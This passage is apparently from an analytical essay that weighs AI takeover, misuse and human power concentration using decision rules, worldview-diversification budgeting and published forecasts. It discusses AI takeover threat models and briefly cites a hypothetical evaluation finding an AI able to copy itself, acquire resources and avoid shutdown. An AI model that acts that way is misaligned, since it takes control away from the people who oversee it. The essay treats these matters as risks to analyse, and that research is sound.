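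A fixed limit also prevents a rejected option from changing the result, which is why they prefer it to the regret measure that robust decision-making normally uses. They argue that it also suits catastrophes better, since a ruined planet is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that leaders want decisions that won't look foolish afterward. But setting the limit requires judgment, and if it is below 16, having several developers does better than audits.

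Counting shares of a range may also bring back the probabilities that people were trying to avoid. If every figure from 0% to 100% is equally credible, the average is 50%, so one might as well use 50%. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible answer that none of the figures in an imprecise credence has to be the correct one, so the weights on them aren't probabilities. They find this harder to say about possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen. The objection therefore seems strongest against claims that a policy is good because it works in most of the simulated futures. Such claims mean little unless the analyst had a reason for simulating those futures and not others.

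### Being cautious about every risk at once

People often respond to deep uncertainty by calling for caution. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), opponents of precautionary AI regulation cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, but even he accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can determine its probability. The article also quotes John McGinnis, who takes the opposing view that regulation would get in the way of extraordinary benefits.

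When measures conflict, it isn't clear what caution requires. A single project reduces the risk of misalignment but increases the risk of power concentration, and keeping several developers does the reverse. A rule against any measure that might contribute to a catastrophe would forbid both, along with the halt. The conflict can also be between generations. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, warns that a bias toward short-term safety can be unfair to later generations. One example would be emergency restrictions that prevent an attack this year but leave a government permanently stronger.

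Minimax regret treats the risks evenly because it puts all the losses on one scale. That scale depends on how bad human takeover is compared with AI takeover, which is itself disputed. In the original table, however, the choice doesn't depend much on that comparison. Shared audits still have the smallest maximum regret when all the losses under unrestrained rulers are multiplied by anything from about 0.3 to 5.

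### When no option is favored

An imprecise credence may not support any option over the others. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a stricter one, associated with the economist Truman Bewley, which ranks one option above another only if the first does at least as well at every probability in the range. If the chance that alignment is hard lies between 20% and 80%, the stricter rule ranks none of the three options above another, because having several developers is best at the bottom of the range, the single project is best at the top, and audits are best in between.

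Philosophers disagree about what a person may do in that situation. Under what Mogensen and Thorstad call the Liberal rule, an option is permissible if it is best on at least one probability in the range, so all three options are permissible. Under the Conservative rule, an option must be best on every probability in the range, so none is permissible. Neither rule helps a government much. It can't avoid choosing, because if it does nothing, the companies carry on as they are, which is the option of several developers without audits.

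The government can try to narrow the range of probabilities. If it could rule out those below 25% and above 74%, audits would be the best option at every probability left. This is much easier than finding the exact probability, and it shows which new evidence would be worth gathering. The government can also compare how far each option could fall short of the best one. Between 20% and 80%, audits are never more than 1.8 points worse than the best option, while several developers can be 10.6 points worse and the single project 17.6. That is a good reason to choose audits even though they aren't best at every probability. If the remaining options could all fall equally far short, the government would have more reason to prefer the one it could most easily undo.

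## Dividing effort among worldviews

A foundation with $100 million can fund work on misalignment, misuse and power concentration at the same time, whereas a government has to decide either for or against having a single AI project. The best-known method for dividing the money is worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind every worldview the donor finds highly plausible. A worldview is a set of moral and empirical beliefs that together imply certain priorities.

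### Karnofsky's argument

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky co-founded, divided its giving among worldviews. He starts with the case against doing so. By his rough figures, campaigns against battery cages buy the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for a cent, while the best malaria charity saves a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good as the charity if the two years are equally valuable, and none if hens can't suffer. Hardly any view in between makes the two equally good, so one is probably far better, and a donor who only wants to do the most good should apparently give everything to whichever seems best. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but that reason doesn't apply to a foundation, which doesn't go bankrupt if it chooses wrongly.

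Karnofsky's reply holds only if several worldviews remain plausible after careful thought and returns diminish steeply. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a grant does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending ten grants' worth on the best one achieves 10 units, while giving one grant to each achieves 14. Spreading the money does more good here only because the grants' values are fairly close. If the best were 100 times as good as the rest, concentrating the money would achieve 200 units and spreading it would achieve 109.

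He also imagines people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money must fund everyone's main cause up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would then achieve perhaps half as much by their own standards, but everyone else would achieve far more by theirs. Dividing effort also has practical benefits. A foundation with experienced staff in several fields can expand quickly in one of them if its views change, and it learns more from trying ten long shots than from trying one.

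*Worldview Diversification*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), lists four worldviews, which emphasize global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and animals. Its main argument is now the moral one that there may be no common scale for comparing the suffering of animals with the survival of civilization. Coefficient Giving therefore divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

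Neither account gives a formula for the budgets. In 2016, Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns seemed to fall steeply or the money could clearly do more elsewhere, using cash transfers to poor people as a rough benchmark. It set a lower bar for especially promising or neglected causes. It could then afford every grant that met these standards, so it could put off the hardest choices.

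Most work on the three AI risks would belong to one of Coefficient Giving's four worldviews, the one about catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's moral argument for dividing effort is also weaker here, because people who fear AI takeover and people who fear dictatorship mostly disagree about what is likely to happen, and both can measure losses as a share of the future's value. But the argument from diminishing returns applies in full, because work on one of these risks looks far less than 10,000 times as valuable as work on another.

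### The mathematics of a divided budget

Suppose a foundation gives each cause a weight, w, for how much good a given amount of progress on it would do, and the weights add up to 1. If returns are constant, each dollar does as much good as the last:

total good = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x is the money each cause receives. Every dollar does the most good in the cause with the largest weight, so the whole budget goes to that cause, even if its weight is only slightly larger than the next.

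If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the money achieves about as much as the last, the total is:

total good = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃

An extra dollar for a cause now adds w/x, where w is the cause's weight and x is the amount it already receives. If w/x is higher for one cause than for another, moving a dollar to the first does more good, so the best division makes w/x equal for all causes. That happens when each cause's share of the budget equals its weight.

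Other curves give results in between. If an extra dollar for a worldview is worth w/x^k, where w is the worldview's weight and x is the amount it already receives, its share is proportional to w^(1/k). Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good implies a k of about 0.7. The flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell has a k of 0.375.

Take three worldviews, each most worried about one of the risks, with weights of 50% for misalignment, 20% for misuse and 30% for power concentration. These weights are invented. A budget of $100 million would then divide as follows, in millions of dollars, rounded:

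| Returns | k | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve used for GiveWell | 0.375 | 74 | 6 | 19 |
| Karnofsky's guess | 0.7 | 57 | 15 | 27 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The foundation also has to count what others spend, because returns depend on the total. Suppose other funders already spend $80 million on misalignment and $10 million on each of the other risks. With logarithmic returns, the combined $200 million should be split into $100 million for misalignment, $40 million for misuse and $60 million for power concentration. The foundation should therefore give $20 million, $30 million and $50 million respectively, even though it gives misalignment the most weight. A donor with the same weights and $5 million or less should give it all to power concentration. Karnofsky similarly advises someone who gives $100,000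 a year not to diversify.

### Setting the weights

The simplest weight is credence, meaning how likely the foundation thinks each worldview is to be right. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who would give 60% of her donations to global health because she has 60% credence in the theory that favors it. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a variant in which imaginary agents for each theory receive resources in proportion to credence and then bargain with one another.

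Dividing effort by credence alone ignores how much is at stake under each worldview. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also counts the stakes, by weighting how good an option would be under each worldview by the credence in that worldview. Suppose doubling the effort on misalignment does 10 units of good if the misalignment worldview is right, and the equivalent figures are 2 for misuse and 5 for power concentration. With credences of 50%, 20% and 30%, the products are 5, 0.4 and 1.5. If returns are logarithmic, the best division of effort is proportional to these products, which gives shares of 72%, 6% and 22%.

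This method favors whoever makes the biggest claims about what is at stake, even with diminishing returns. If people worried about misuse say 1,000 units are at stake instead of 2, misuse gets 97% of the budget, even though the foundation thinks they are only 20% likely to be right.

Nick Bostrom and others suggested another approach, a moral parliament, which treats rival moral theories like delegates. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) develops this idea. The result depends on the parliament's rules. If the most popular worldview decides everything, misalignment gets the whole budget, but if each delegation controls its own share, the budget is split 50, 20 and 30.

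In an earlier draft of that paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula from bargaining theory, the Nash solution. It selects the option that maximizes:

(gain under theory 1)^p₁ × (gain under theory 2)^p₂ × …

Each p is a credence, and each gain is measured from a "disagreement point", the outcome if bargaining fails. Taking logarithms turns the product into a credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. If the disagreement point is spending nothing, the formula divides the $100 million into $50 million, $20 million and $30 million, even when returns are constant. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change the best option, so exaggerating them doesn't help.

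But a lottery that gives the entire budget to one cause, with chances of 50%, 20% and 30%, satisfies the formula equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin, so the formula probably doesn't capture why people split. They tentatively conclude in the draft that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, but leave the question open in the published paper.

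### How much the method matters

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built a tool that lets people fill a moral parliament with delegates and try different rules. As a test, it roughly modeled the effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, using a 2019 survey to set the mix of moral views. The parliament funded nine hypothetical projects under each rule, with the same delegates and projects each time. When the parliament followed the most popular worldview, it favored projects against global catastrophes. Expected choiceworthiness divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare, while ranked-choice voting favored shrimp welfare. Approval voting, bargaining and a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview controls its own share of the money, all spread funding widely.

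Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a newer model that uses estimates for real funds. In its example, a donor has $10 million and two worldviews that differ only in how they treat extreme estimates. The donor has 20% credence in taking the estimates at face value and 80% in distrusting the most optimistic ones. If each worldview controls its share of the money, $8 million goes to GiveWell's fund for global health and $2 million to Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks. Under expected choiceworthiness, Sentinel Bio gets everything. At face value it scores about 10³¹, because the model counts all the future people an extinction would prevent, while GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000. That difference is too large for the 80% credence in the other worldview to offset.

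Distrusting the top few percent of outcomes also changed the score of the model's AI fund from about 10³⁰ to about −3 × 10³¹, which means that grants to reduce AI risk are then harmful on average in the model. A donor therefore learns little from the score about whether AI safety grants do good without first deciding how much to trust rare, very good outcomes.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model behind its fund runs six methods and averages their results, weighted by the credence given to each. This keeps any one method from determining the whole result, but somebody still has to choose the credences. The *Methodology* also warns that small changes in how the risk of extinction is divided among AI, biological and nuclear threats can shift large parts of the budget. It seems wise for a foundation choosing among AI risks to run several methods and put the most trust in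 grants that do well under nearly all of them.

### When worldviews want opposite things

Dividing money among worldviews works when the grants' effects add up, but some grants cancel each other out. Suppose a foundation gives $6 million to a campaign for the single national project, because the project might reduce racing, and $4 million to a campaign against it, because the project might lead to a dictatorship. If the campaigns are equally effective, the result is about the same as spending $2 million on the first campaign and wasting $8 million. Rethink Priorities lists such interactions between grants among the limitations of its model and thinks they may matter most for AI, where many groups try to influence policy in the same countries. A foundation should therefore estimate the project's overall effect before supporting one side or neither.

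The government's problem is harder because it can't build 60% of a national project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the bargaining formula selects a lottery when the only two options are the project and separate developers, and the disagreement point is the worst result for each worldview. A government with 60% credence in the worldview that favors the project would then build it with 60% probability, and few citizens would accept a lottery for such a decision.

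A third option can remove the need for a lottery. In the invented example used to compare decision rules, shared audits of several developers were not the best choice in either scenario, but they came close in both. Suppose one worldview expects alignment to be hard and rulers to accept limits, while the other expects the reverse. The bargaining formula then selects shared audits when credence in the first worldview is between about 15% and 60%, while minimizing expected loss selects them between about 25% and 74%. At 80%, bargaining chooses between audits and the single project with even odds, while minimizing expected loss selects the project.

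All this assumes that the disagreement point is the worst result for each worldview. If failed bargaining instead means that several developers carry on without audits, the second worldview already has its favorite option. The formula never selects anything that leaves a worldview worse off than the disagreement point, so the developers carry on without audits however confident the government is that alignment is hard. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no uniquely convincing way to choose this point. The choice matters a great deal in politics, because people who like the status quo can often block a change without offering anything in return.

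Combining decisions also creates room for compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is torn between two moral theories and faces two unrelated choices. One choice matters a lot under the first theory and only slightly under the second, and the reverse is true of the other choice. Under the formula, she would toss a coin for each choice if she settled them separately. Settling them together lets her follow each theory on the choice where it has more at stake, which is much better by both theories' standards.

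Legislators could do something similar with AI. Suppose one group cares mostly about a power to halt dangerous training runs and would slightly prefer that courts couldn't delay its use. Another cares mostly about court review and would slightly prefer that the power didn't exist. A law that creates the power and subjects it to court review gives each group most of what it wants. The single project is less suited to this kind of deal because both groups care intensely about the same decision.

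### Trading for audits and security

People with different worldviews can also gain by trading when their goals differ but don't conflict. Suppose the foundation appoints an officer for each of three worldviews and gives them budgets of $50 million, $20 million and $30 million. Each officer thinks a dollar spent on protecting model weights does 60% as much good as a dollar spent on their favorite work. Returns are constant, to keep the arithmetic simple.

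| Officer | Good done if each funds only their favorite | Good done if all fund security |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50 | 60 |
| Misuse | 20 | 60 |
| Power concentration | 30 | 60 |

Each column shows the good done by that officer's standards, where one unit is the good done by $1 million spent on their favorite work. All three do better if they fund security together. But none would start alone, because an officer who moves a dollar from their favorite work to security loses 40 cents' worth of good while the others gain. An agreement to fund security has to bind everyone, or each officer will be tempted to let the others pay.

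The officer with the most money gains least from pooling. If security were worth only 45% as much as each officer's favorite work, the misalignment officer would get 45 from full pooling instead of 50 and would refuse. All three would still gain from a smaller trade, in which the other two put all their money into security and the misalignment officer adds between $17 million and $41 million.

Audits for secret loyalties and tampering could serve the same purpose for the officers who fear misalignment and power concentration. In an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a compromise has 70% of the value of the best option under each of two theories, while each theory's best option is worthless under the other. Bargaining selects the compromise whenever credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. In practice, returns diminish, so the officers would pool their money only until another dollar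 for security did less for them jointly than a dollar spent on one officer's favorite measure. They would also need to check that the shared measures help both sides, since security that excludes outside inspectors can make a coup easier.

### How funders divide their money

Funders mostly divide their published budgets by field, such as AI or biosecurity, and these fields don't match the three risks. A grant to an AI policy group might pay for work on both misalignment and coups, while biosecurity grants help against natural pandemics as well as misuse.

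Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a pooled fund in May that compares giving opportunities directly instead of first setting a budget for each cause. Its three funds for catastrophic risk cover AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. None is specifically for power concentration, though the organization is studying whether it can add non-partisan work to protect democracy. In its first round, it distributed more than $700,000 across all the funds in its model, which also include global health and animal welfare. It is less confident in its split among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in its other splits, because that split depends on very uncertain estimates of how much each danger adds to extinction risk.

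The clearest funding figure for power concentration is still the single $4 million round of grants that 80,000 Hours knew of in 2025. Going by the head counts compared earlier, about 3% of the people working on AI safety or AI-enabled power concentration work on power concentration. With logarithmic returns, that share is right only if power concentration deserves about 3% of the weight. Someone who thought human takeover was as likely as AI takeover but a tenth as bad would want about 9%, assuming both were equally tractable. Power concentration's current share therefore looks too small even on fairly modest assumptions, although the case for increasing it weakens if returns diminish more slowly.

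### Objections to dividing by worldview

Giving worldviews equal shares requires deciding what counts as one worldview. If a foundation divides its money equally among worldviews focused on misalignment, misuse and power concentration, misalignment gets a third. If it counts fear of coups by officials and fear of coups by executives as separate worldviews, misalignment gets a quarter, although nobody has learned anything new. Weights based on credence avoid this problem in principle, because splitting a worldview also splits its credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that their formula avoids it for identical copies of a theory. But people who guess credences for a list may give a topic more weight because it appears twice, so it is worth repeating the exercise with a different list.

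Separate budgets can also lead a foundation to pay different prices for the same good. Suppose the misalignment officer can fund either of two equally useful alignment projects. One costs $5 million, and the other costs $6 million but also slightly reduces the risk of a coup. The officer doesn't think the extra benefit is worth $1 million and picks the cheaper project. The power concentration officer pays $2 million elsewhere for the same reduction in coup risk. The foundation has spent $7 million on what it could have bought for $6 million. Letting officers pay part of each other's grants would fix this case, but only if they know about each other's options.

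Rethink Priorities objects to fixing budgets by cause at all, because donors fund particular projects, and projects within a cause differ enormously in value. A budget can also go out of date as a field's best opportunities get funded. For AI risks, these are strong reasons to keep budgets flexible, especially because much useful work affects more than one risk. But comparing every project on one scale brings back the problem of extreme estimates, so a minimum budget for each plausible worldview still seems sensible.

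Finally, a division of effort that is reasonable for one foundation can be risky for a field that depends on that foundation. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. If its staff underrate a danger, few other funders can make up the difference. Organizations that need its money also have a reason to choose work its staff will like. Having several worldviews inside one foundation helps less than having several independent foundations, because the same leadership decides which worldviews to include.

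More funders would bring a different risk, because if each can act alone, a harmful project needs only one backer. This matters for work on coups, where publicity could give ideas to people who want to seize power. A few large, independent funders who tell one another why they rejected a proposal would probably be safer than one dominant funder or many small ones.

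## What forecasts and surveys say, and whether the ranking survives disagreement

Dividing a budget among the three risks requires an estimate of how likely each one is, as does calculating a break-even value for the single project. Forecasters have published many estimates for AI takeover, fewer for misuse and very few for human takeover. Estimates for AI takeover range from well under 1% to about 50%, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

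### Estimates from before 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-term questions) made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1% and 0.38%. For engineered pathogens, the corresponding medians were 3% and 1% among experts on biological risk, and 0.8% and 0.01% among superforecasters.

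The two groups disagreed about extinction from AI by a factor of eight, but both ranked AI above engineered pathogens on both questions. That is some evidence that a ranking can survive disagreement about the probabilities. But engineered pathogens are an imperfect stand-in for misuse, since someone could make one without AI, and misuse also includes cyberattacks. The tournament also counted deaths, so neither a bloodless coup nor an AI takeover that left everyone alive would have qualified.

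In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and worded its questions differently for different groups. The median answer was 5% for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It was 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The difference in wording therefore shifted the median at least as much as many real disagreements would.

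The same survey is one of the few to cover all three risks, though its questions were about concern instead of probability. Seventy-three percent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought this of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks AI takeover by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of AI by then, and 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that building an aligned system would be much harder than building one that merely looks attractive to deploy, 65% that some deployed systems would seek power in harmful ways, 40% that this would grow into the disempowerment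 of humanity, and 95% that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six gives about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### Estimates from late 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gives his estimates as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 16, he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers didn't significantly slow down to take precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year unless development slows.

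The week before, Christiano had given three lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the chance of AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. Under his definition, which doesn't require anyone to die, AI systems would run things as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

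These numbers are roughly consistent. If AI can take over within a year only by becoming superintelligent, then at full speed superintelligence would have to lead to takeover more than 30% of the time. A 50% chance over three years equals a steady risk of about 21% a year, although Christiano expects much of the risk to come later in the period.

People who repeat the numbers tend to drop the conditions. Constantin (2026) gives the conditions in the article, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, has only the figure. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano sees a "high risk" within three years but gives no number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, turns the coin flip into a 50% chance that things end disastrously. According to Wells's subtitle, AI will probably kill most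 of us, but in the passage Wells quotes, Christiano only called it reasonably likely that many people would die.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the more pessimistic view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI and expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's. It also quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He once said that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%, so a summary of expert opinion could quote him accurately with either figure.

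Much of the disagreement is about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that rapid, self-reinforcing progress produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year.

### The estimate for power concentration

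*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for human takeover, an approximately 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Most of this risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. nonplus rates these routes lower mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

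These figures have wide ranges. nonplus reached them by combining gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can reveal inconsistencies in someone's beliefs, but it adds no observations of the world.

Adding up the probabilities of listed routes also biases the total upward, because people are reluctant to give anything on a list a probability near zero. A forecaster who never goes below 1% reaches at least 10% with ten routes and 20% with twenty. Carlsmith's method is vulnerable to the opposite bias, because multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a small number unless each step is very likely. Six steps at 60% give 5%, and six at 80% give 26%. Comparing a sum over routes with a product over steps could therefore make human takeover look too likely relative to AI takeover, even if the same person produced both estimates.

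The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a higher estimate, a more than 50% chance that the current trajectory leads to stable autocracy by default. A simulation in the post suggests that the chance to prevent this ends around 2027. The author expects the post to be wrong in specific ways and asks for criticism of the model's assumptions. Stable autocracy is also a broader outcome than control by fewer than 25 people, since a ruling party can have thousands of powerful members.

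To judge a single national project, the risk from each route to power concentration matters more than the total. The project could make it easier for a president to team up with the leading AI developer by putting them in the same organization. It could also make it harder for a foreign autocracy to overtake the United States, if it widened the American lead. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these two routes accounts for 6 of the 23 percentage points, company leaders acting alone for 8, and everything else for 3. If the project doubles the risk from a president working with a company, cuts the risk from a foreign autocracy by a third and halves the risk from company leaders, the total stays at 23%. If it instead raises the risk from company leaders by half, because no competitor is left to expose them, the total rises to 31%. Both assumptions about company leaders are defensible, and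 the published 23% is compatible with either.

### Putting the figures on one scale

Christiano's coin flip and the 23% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI takeover is about twice as likely as human takeover. The coin flip covers three years of development at full speed, whereas the 23% covers an indefinite future after superintelligence. The 23% also applies only to futures in which developers have solved alignment, which mostly rules out AI takeover. If half of all futures end in AI takeover, the 23% can apply to at most the other half, which makes the overall chance of human takeover 11.5% or less.

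Comparing the two risks therefore requires estimating the chance that developers solve alignment. Christiano gives no direct estimate, but in Patel's summary, he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He also hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves. Several approaches together could do better than any one of them. If two independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 64% chance that at least one worked. But approaches probably tend to fail for the same reasons, so treating them as independent is too optimistic.

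The table below uses four values. It assumes that superintelligence arrives, that AI takes over half the time if alignment isn't solved and never if it is, and that small groups take over only if alignment is solved. The figures for human takeover are minimums because small groups might also succeed with AI that is only partly aligned.

The last column gives the break-even severity of human takeover for the single project. The published figures describe how large the risks are, not what the project would do to them, so this column borrows the proportions of the earlier invented example. In that example, the project cuts AI takeover and misuse by a fifth and raises human takeover by three fifths. A misuse catastrophe has a 3% chance, which is the biological experts' figure from the 2022 tournament, and a severity of 0.1. The formula becomes:

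break-even s = (0.2 × chance of AI takeover + 0.02 × chance of misuse catastrophe) ÷ (0.6 × chance of human takeover)

| Chance that alignment is solved | Human takeover | AI takeover | Break-even value of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6% | 40% | 2.92 |
| 50% | 11.5% | 25% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 18.4% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 21.9% | 2.5% | 0.04 |

On these assumptions, AI takeover is more likely than human takeover if alignment has less than about a 68% chance of being solved, and less likely if the chance is higher. The same 23% figure is therefore consistent with either ranking.

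The case for the project also weakens as the chance of solving alignment rises. Someone who thinks human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover should favor the project if they put that chance below about 60%, and oppose it if they put it higher. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is about 42%. People who are optimistic about alignment therefore have more reason to oppose a merger, even if they worry less than most about AI in general.

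These percentages are still conditional on superintelligence arriving. If it has only an 80% chance of arriving this century, the chance of human takeover in the second row falls from 11.5% to 9.2%. The chance of AI takeover falls by the same proportion, so the break-even value hardly changes.

### Which inputs change the choice

A cruder test takes low, middle and high values from the published estimates and combines them freely. For AI takeover, the low value is the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, the middle is the AI researchers' 10%, and the high is Christiano's coin flip. For human takeover, the low and middle values are converted from the 23%, and the high is the forum author's 50%. Each cell gives the break-even value of s:

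| | AI takeover 0.38% | AI takeover 10% | AI takeover 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover 4.6% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| Human takeover 11.5% | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Human takeover 50% | below 0.01 | 0.07 | impossible |

The last cell is impossible because the three risks would sum to more than 100%. Some of the others describe beliefs that hardly anyone holds. The top left cell, for example, combines a 20% chance of solving alignment with almost no chance that unsolved alignment leads to takeover. But the table shows that no choice about the project is safe across all the published estimates. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure should reject the project at almost any s. Someone who accepts both the coin-flip estimate and the lowest figure for human takeover should support it unless they think rule by a few people is more than three times as bad as rule by AI.

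Changing one input at a time shows where this sensitivity comes from. At the starting point, the chance of solving alignment is 50% and the break-even value is 0.73.

| Input | Low and high values | Break-even s at low value | Break-even s at high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is solved | 20%, 80% | 2.92 | 0.19 |
| Chance of AI takeover if it isn't | 10%, 90% | 0.15 | 1.31 |
| Chance of human takeover if it is | 6%, 40% | 2.81 | 0.42 |
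| Share of AI takeovers the project prevents | 0%, 40% | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| Rise in human takeover from the project | 20%, 100% | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| Chance of a misuse catastrophe | 1%, 5% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Chance that superintelligence arrives | 20%, 100% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

For someone who puts s at 0.5, any of the first five inputs can reverse the choice, but the last two can't. Misuse has little effect, as in the original example. Making it ten times as likely, or making it as bad as AI takeover, raises the break-even value only to 0.81.

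The chance of misuse can still change other decisions. Suppose a rule that restricts access to the strongest models halves the chance of a misuse catastrophe but raises the chance of human takeover by 5%, from 11.5% to about 12.1%. If the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 3% without the rule, the rule lowers expected loss only when s is below 0.26. If it is 30%, that limit rises to 2.6. A decision on access restrictions therefore needs a much better estimate of misuse risk than a decision on a merger does.

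The chance of superintelligence has little effect on the ranking because it scales both takeover risks equally. It does affect the size of the stakes, so a project that is barely worth its cost if superintelligence is certain wouldn't be worth it if the chance were only one in five.

MIRI's position falls outside the table's range. If superintelligence built with current methods almost always causes extinction, the break-even value is very high, but that isn't a good reason to support the merged project. If it used the same methods, it would presumably also fail, so it wouldn't prevent a fifth of AI takeovers. On this view, the project is worth having only if it makes it easier to stop development.

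If a measure lowers both takeover risks, as audits for secret loyalties may, disagreement over the forecasts affects only how much to spend on it.

### Why debate changed so few minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether forecasters who disagree this much would learn from each other. It had 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, spend eight weeks discussing the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Neither group moved much toward the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

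The institute found little sign that the two sides had misunderstood each other. They differed little about what AI would do by 2030, but disagreed about what would come afterward and, to some extent, about how the world works in general. The skeptics expected change to be slow and society to adapt. The two sides were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, for example through a major fall in population or well-being. The skeptics' median probability was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%.

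Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap of about 20 points by only one point on average.

To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried group is right as if it is wrong, and few events before 2030 are that informative. An event three times as likely if the worried group is right would raise the skeptic's estimate from 0.12% to 0.36% and a worried participant's from 20% to 43%. The gap in percentage points would more than double, even though both had reacted correctly to the same evidence.

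People can sometimes agree on what to do without closing such a gap. Patel expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to disagree much more than they did. Both thought a 20% chance of such rapid progress before 2029 was enough to need a plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary. They still disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and whether the good behavior of current systems is evidence about that. Tom Davidson and his critics have the same dispute when they argue about how bad an AI takeover would be, so people who agree that a plan is needed may still disagree about the single project.

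### What a good track record shows

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the things they give a 10% chance happen, and similarly for every other figure. Checking this takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Nobody can compile such a record for AI takeovers, so short-term questions have to serve as a substitute.

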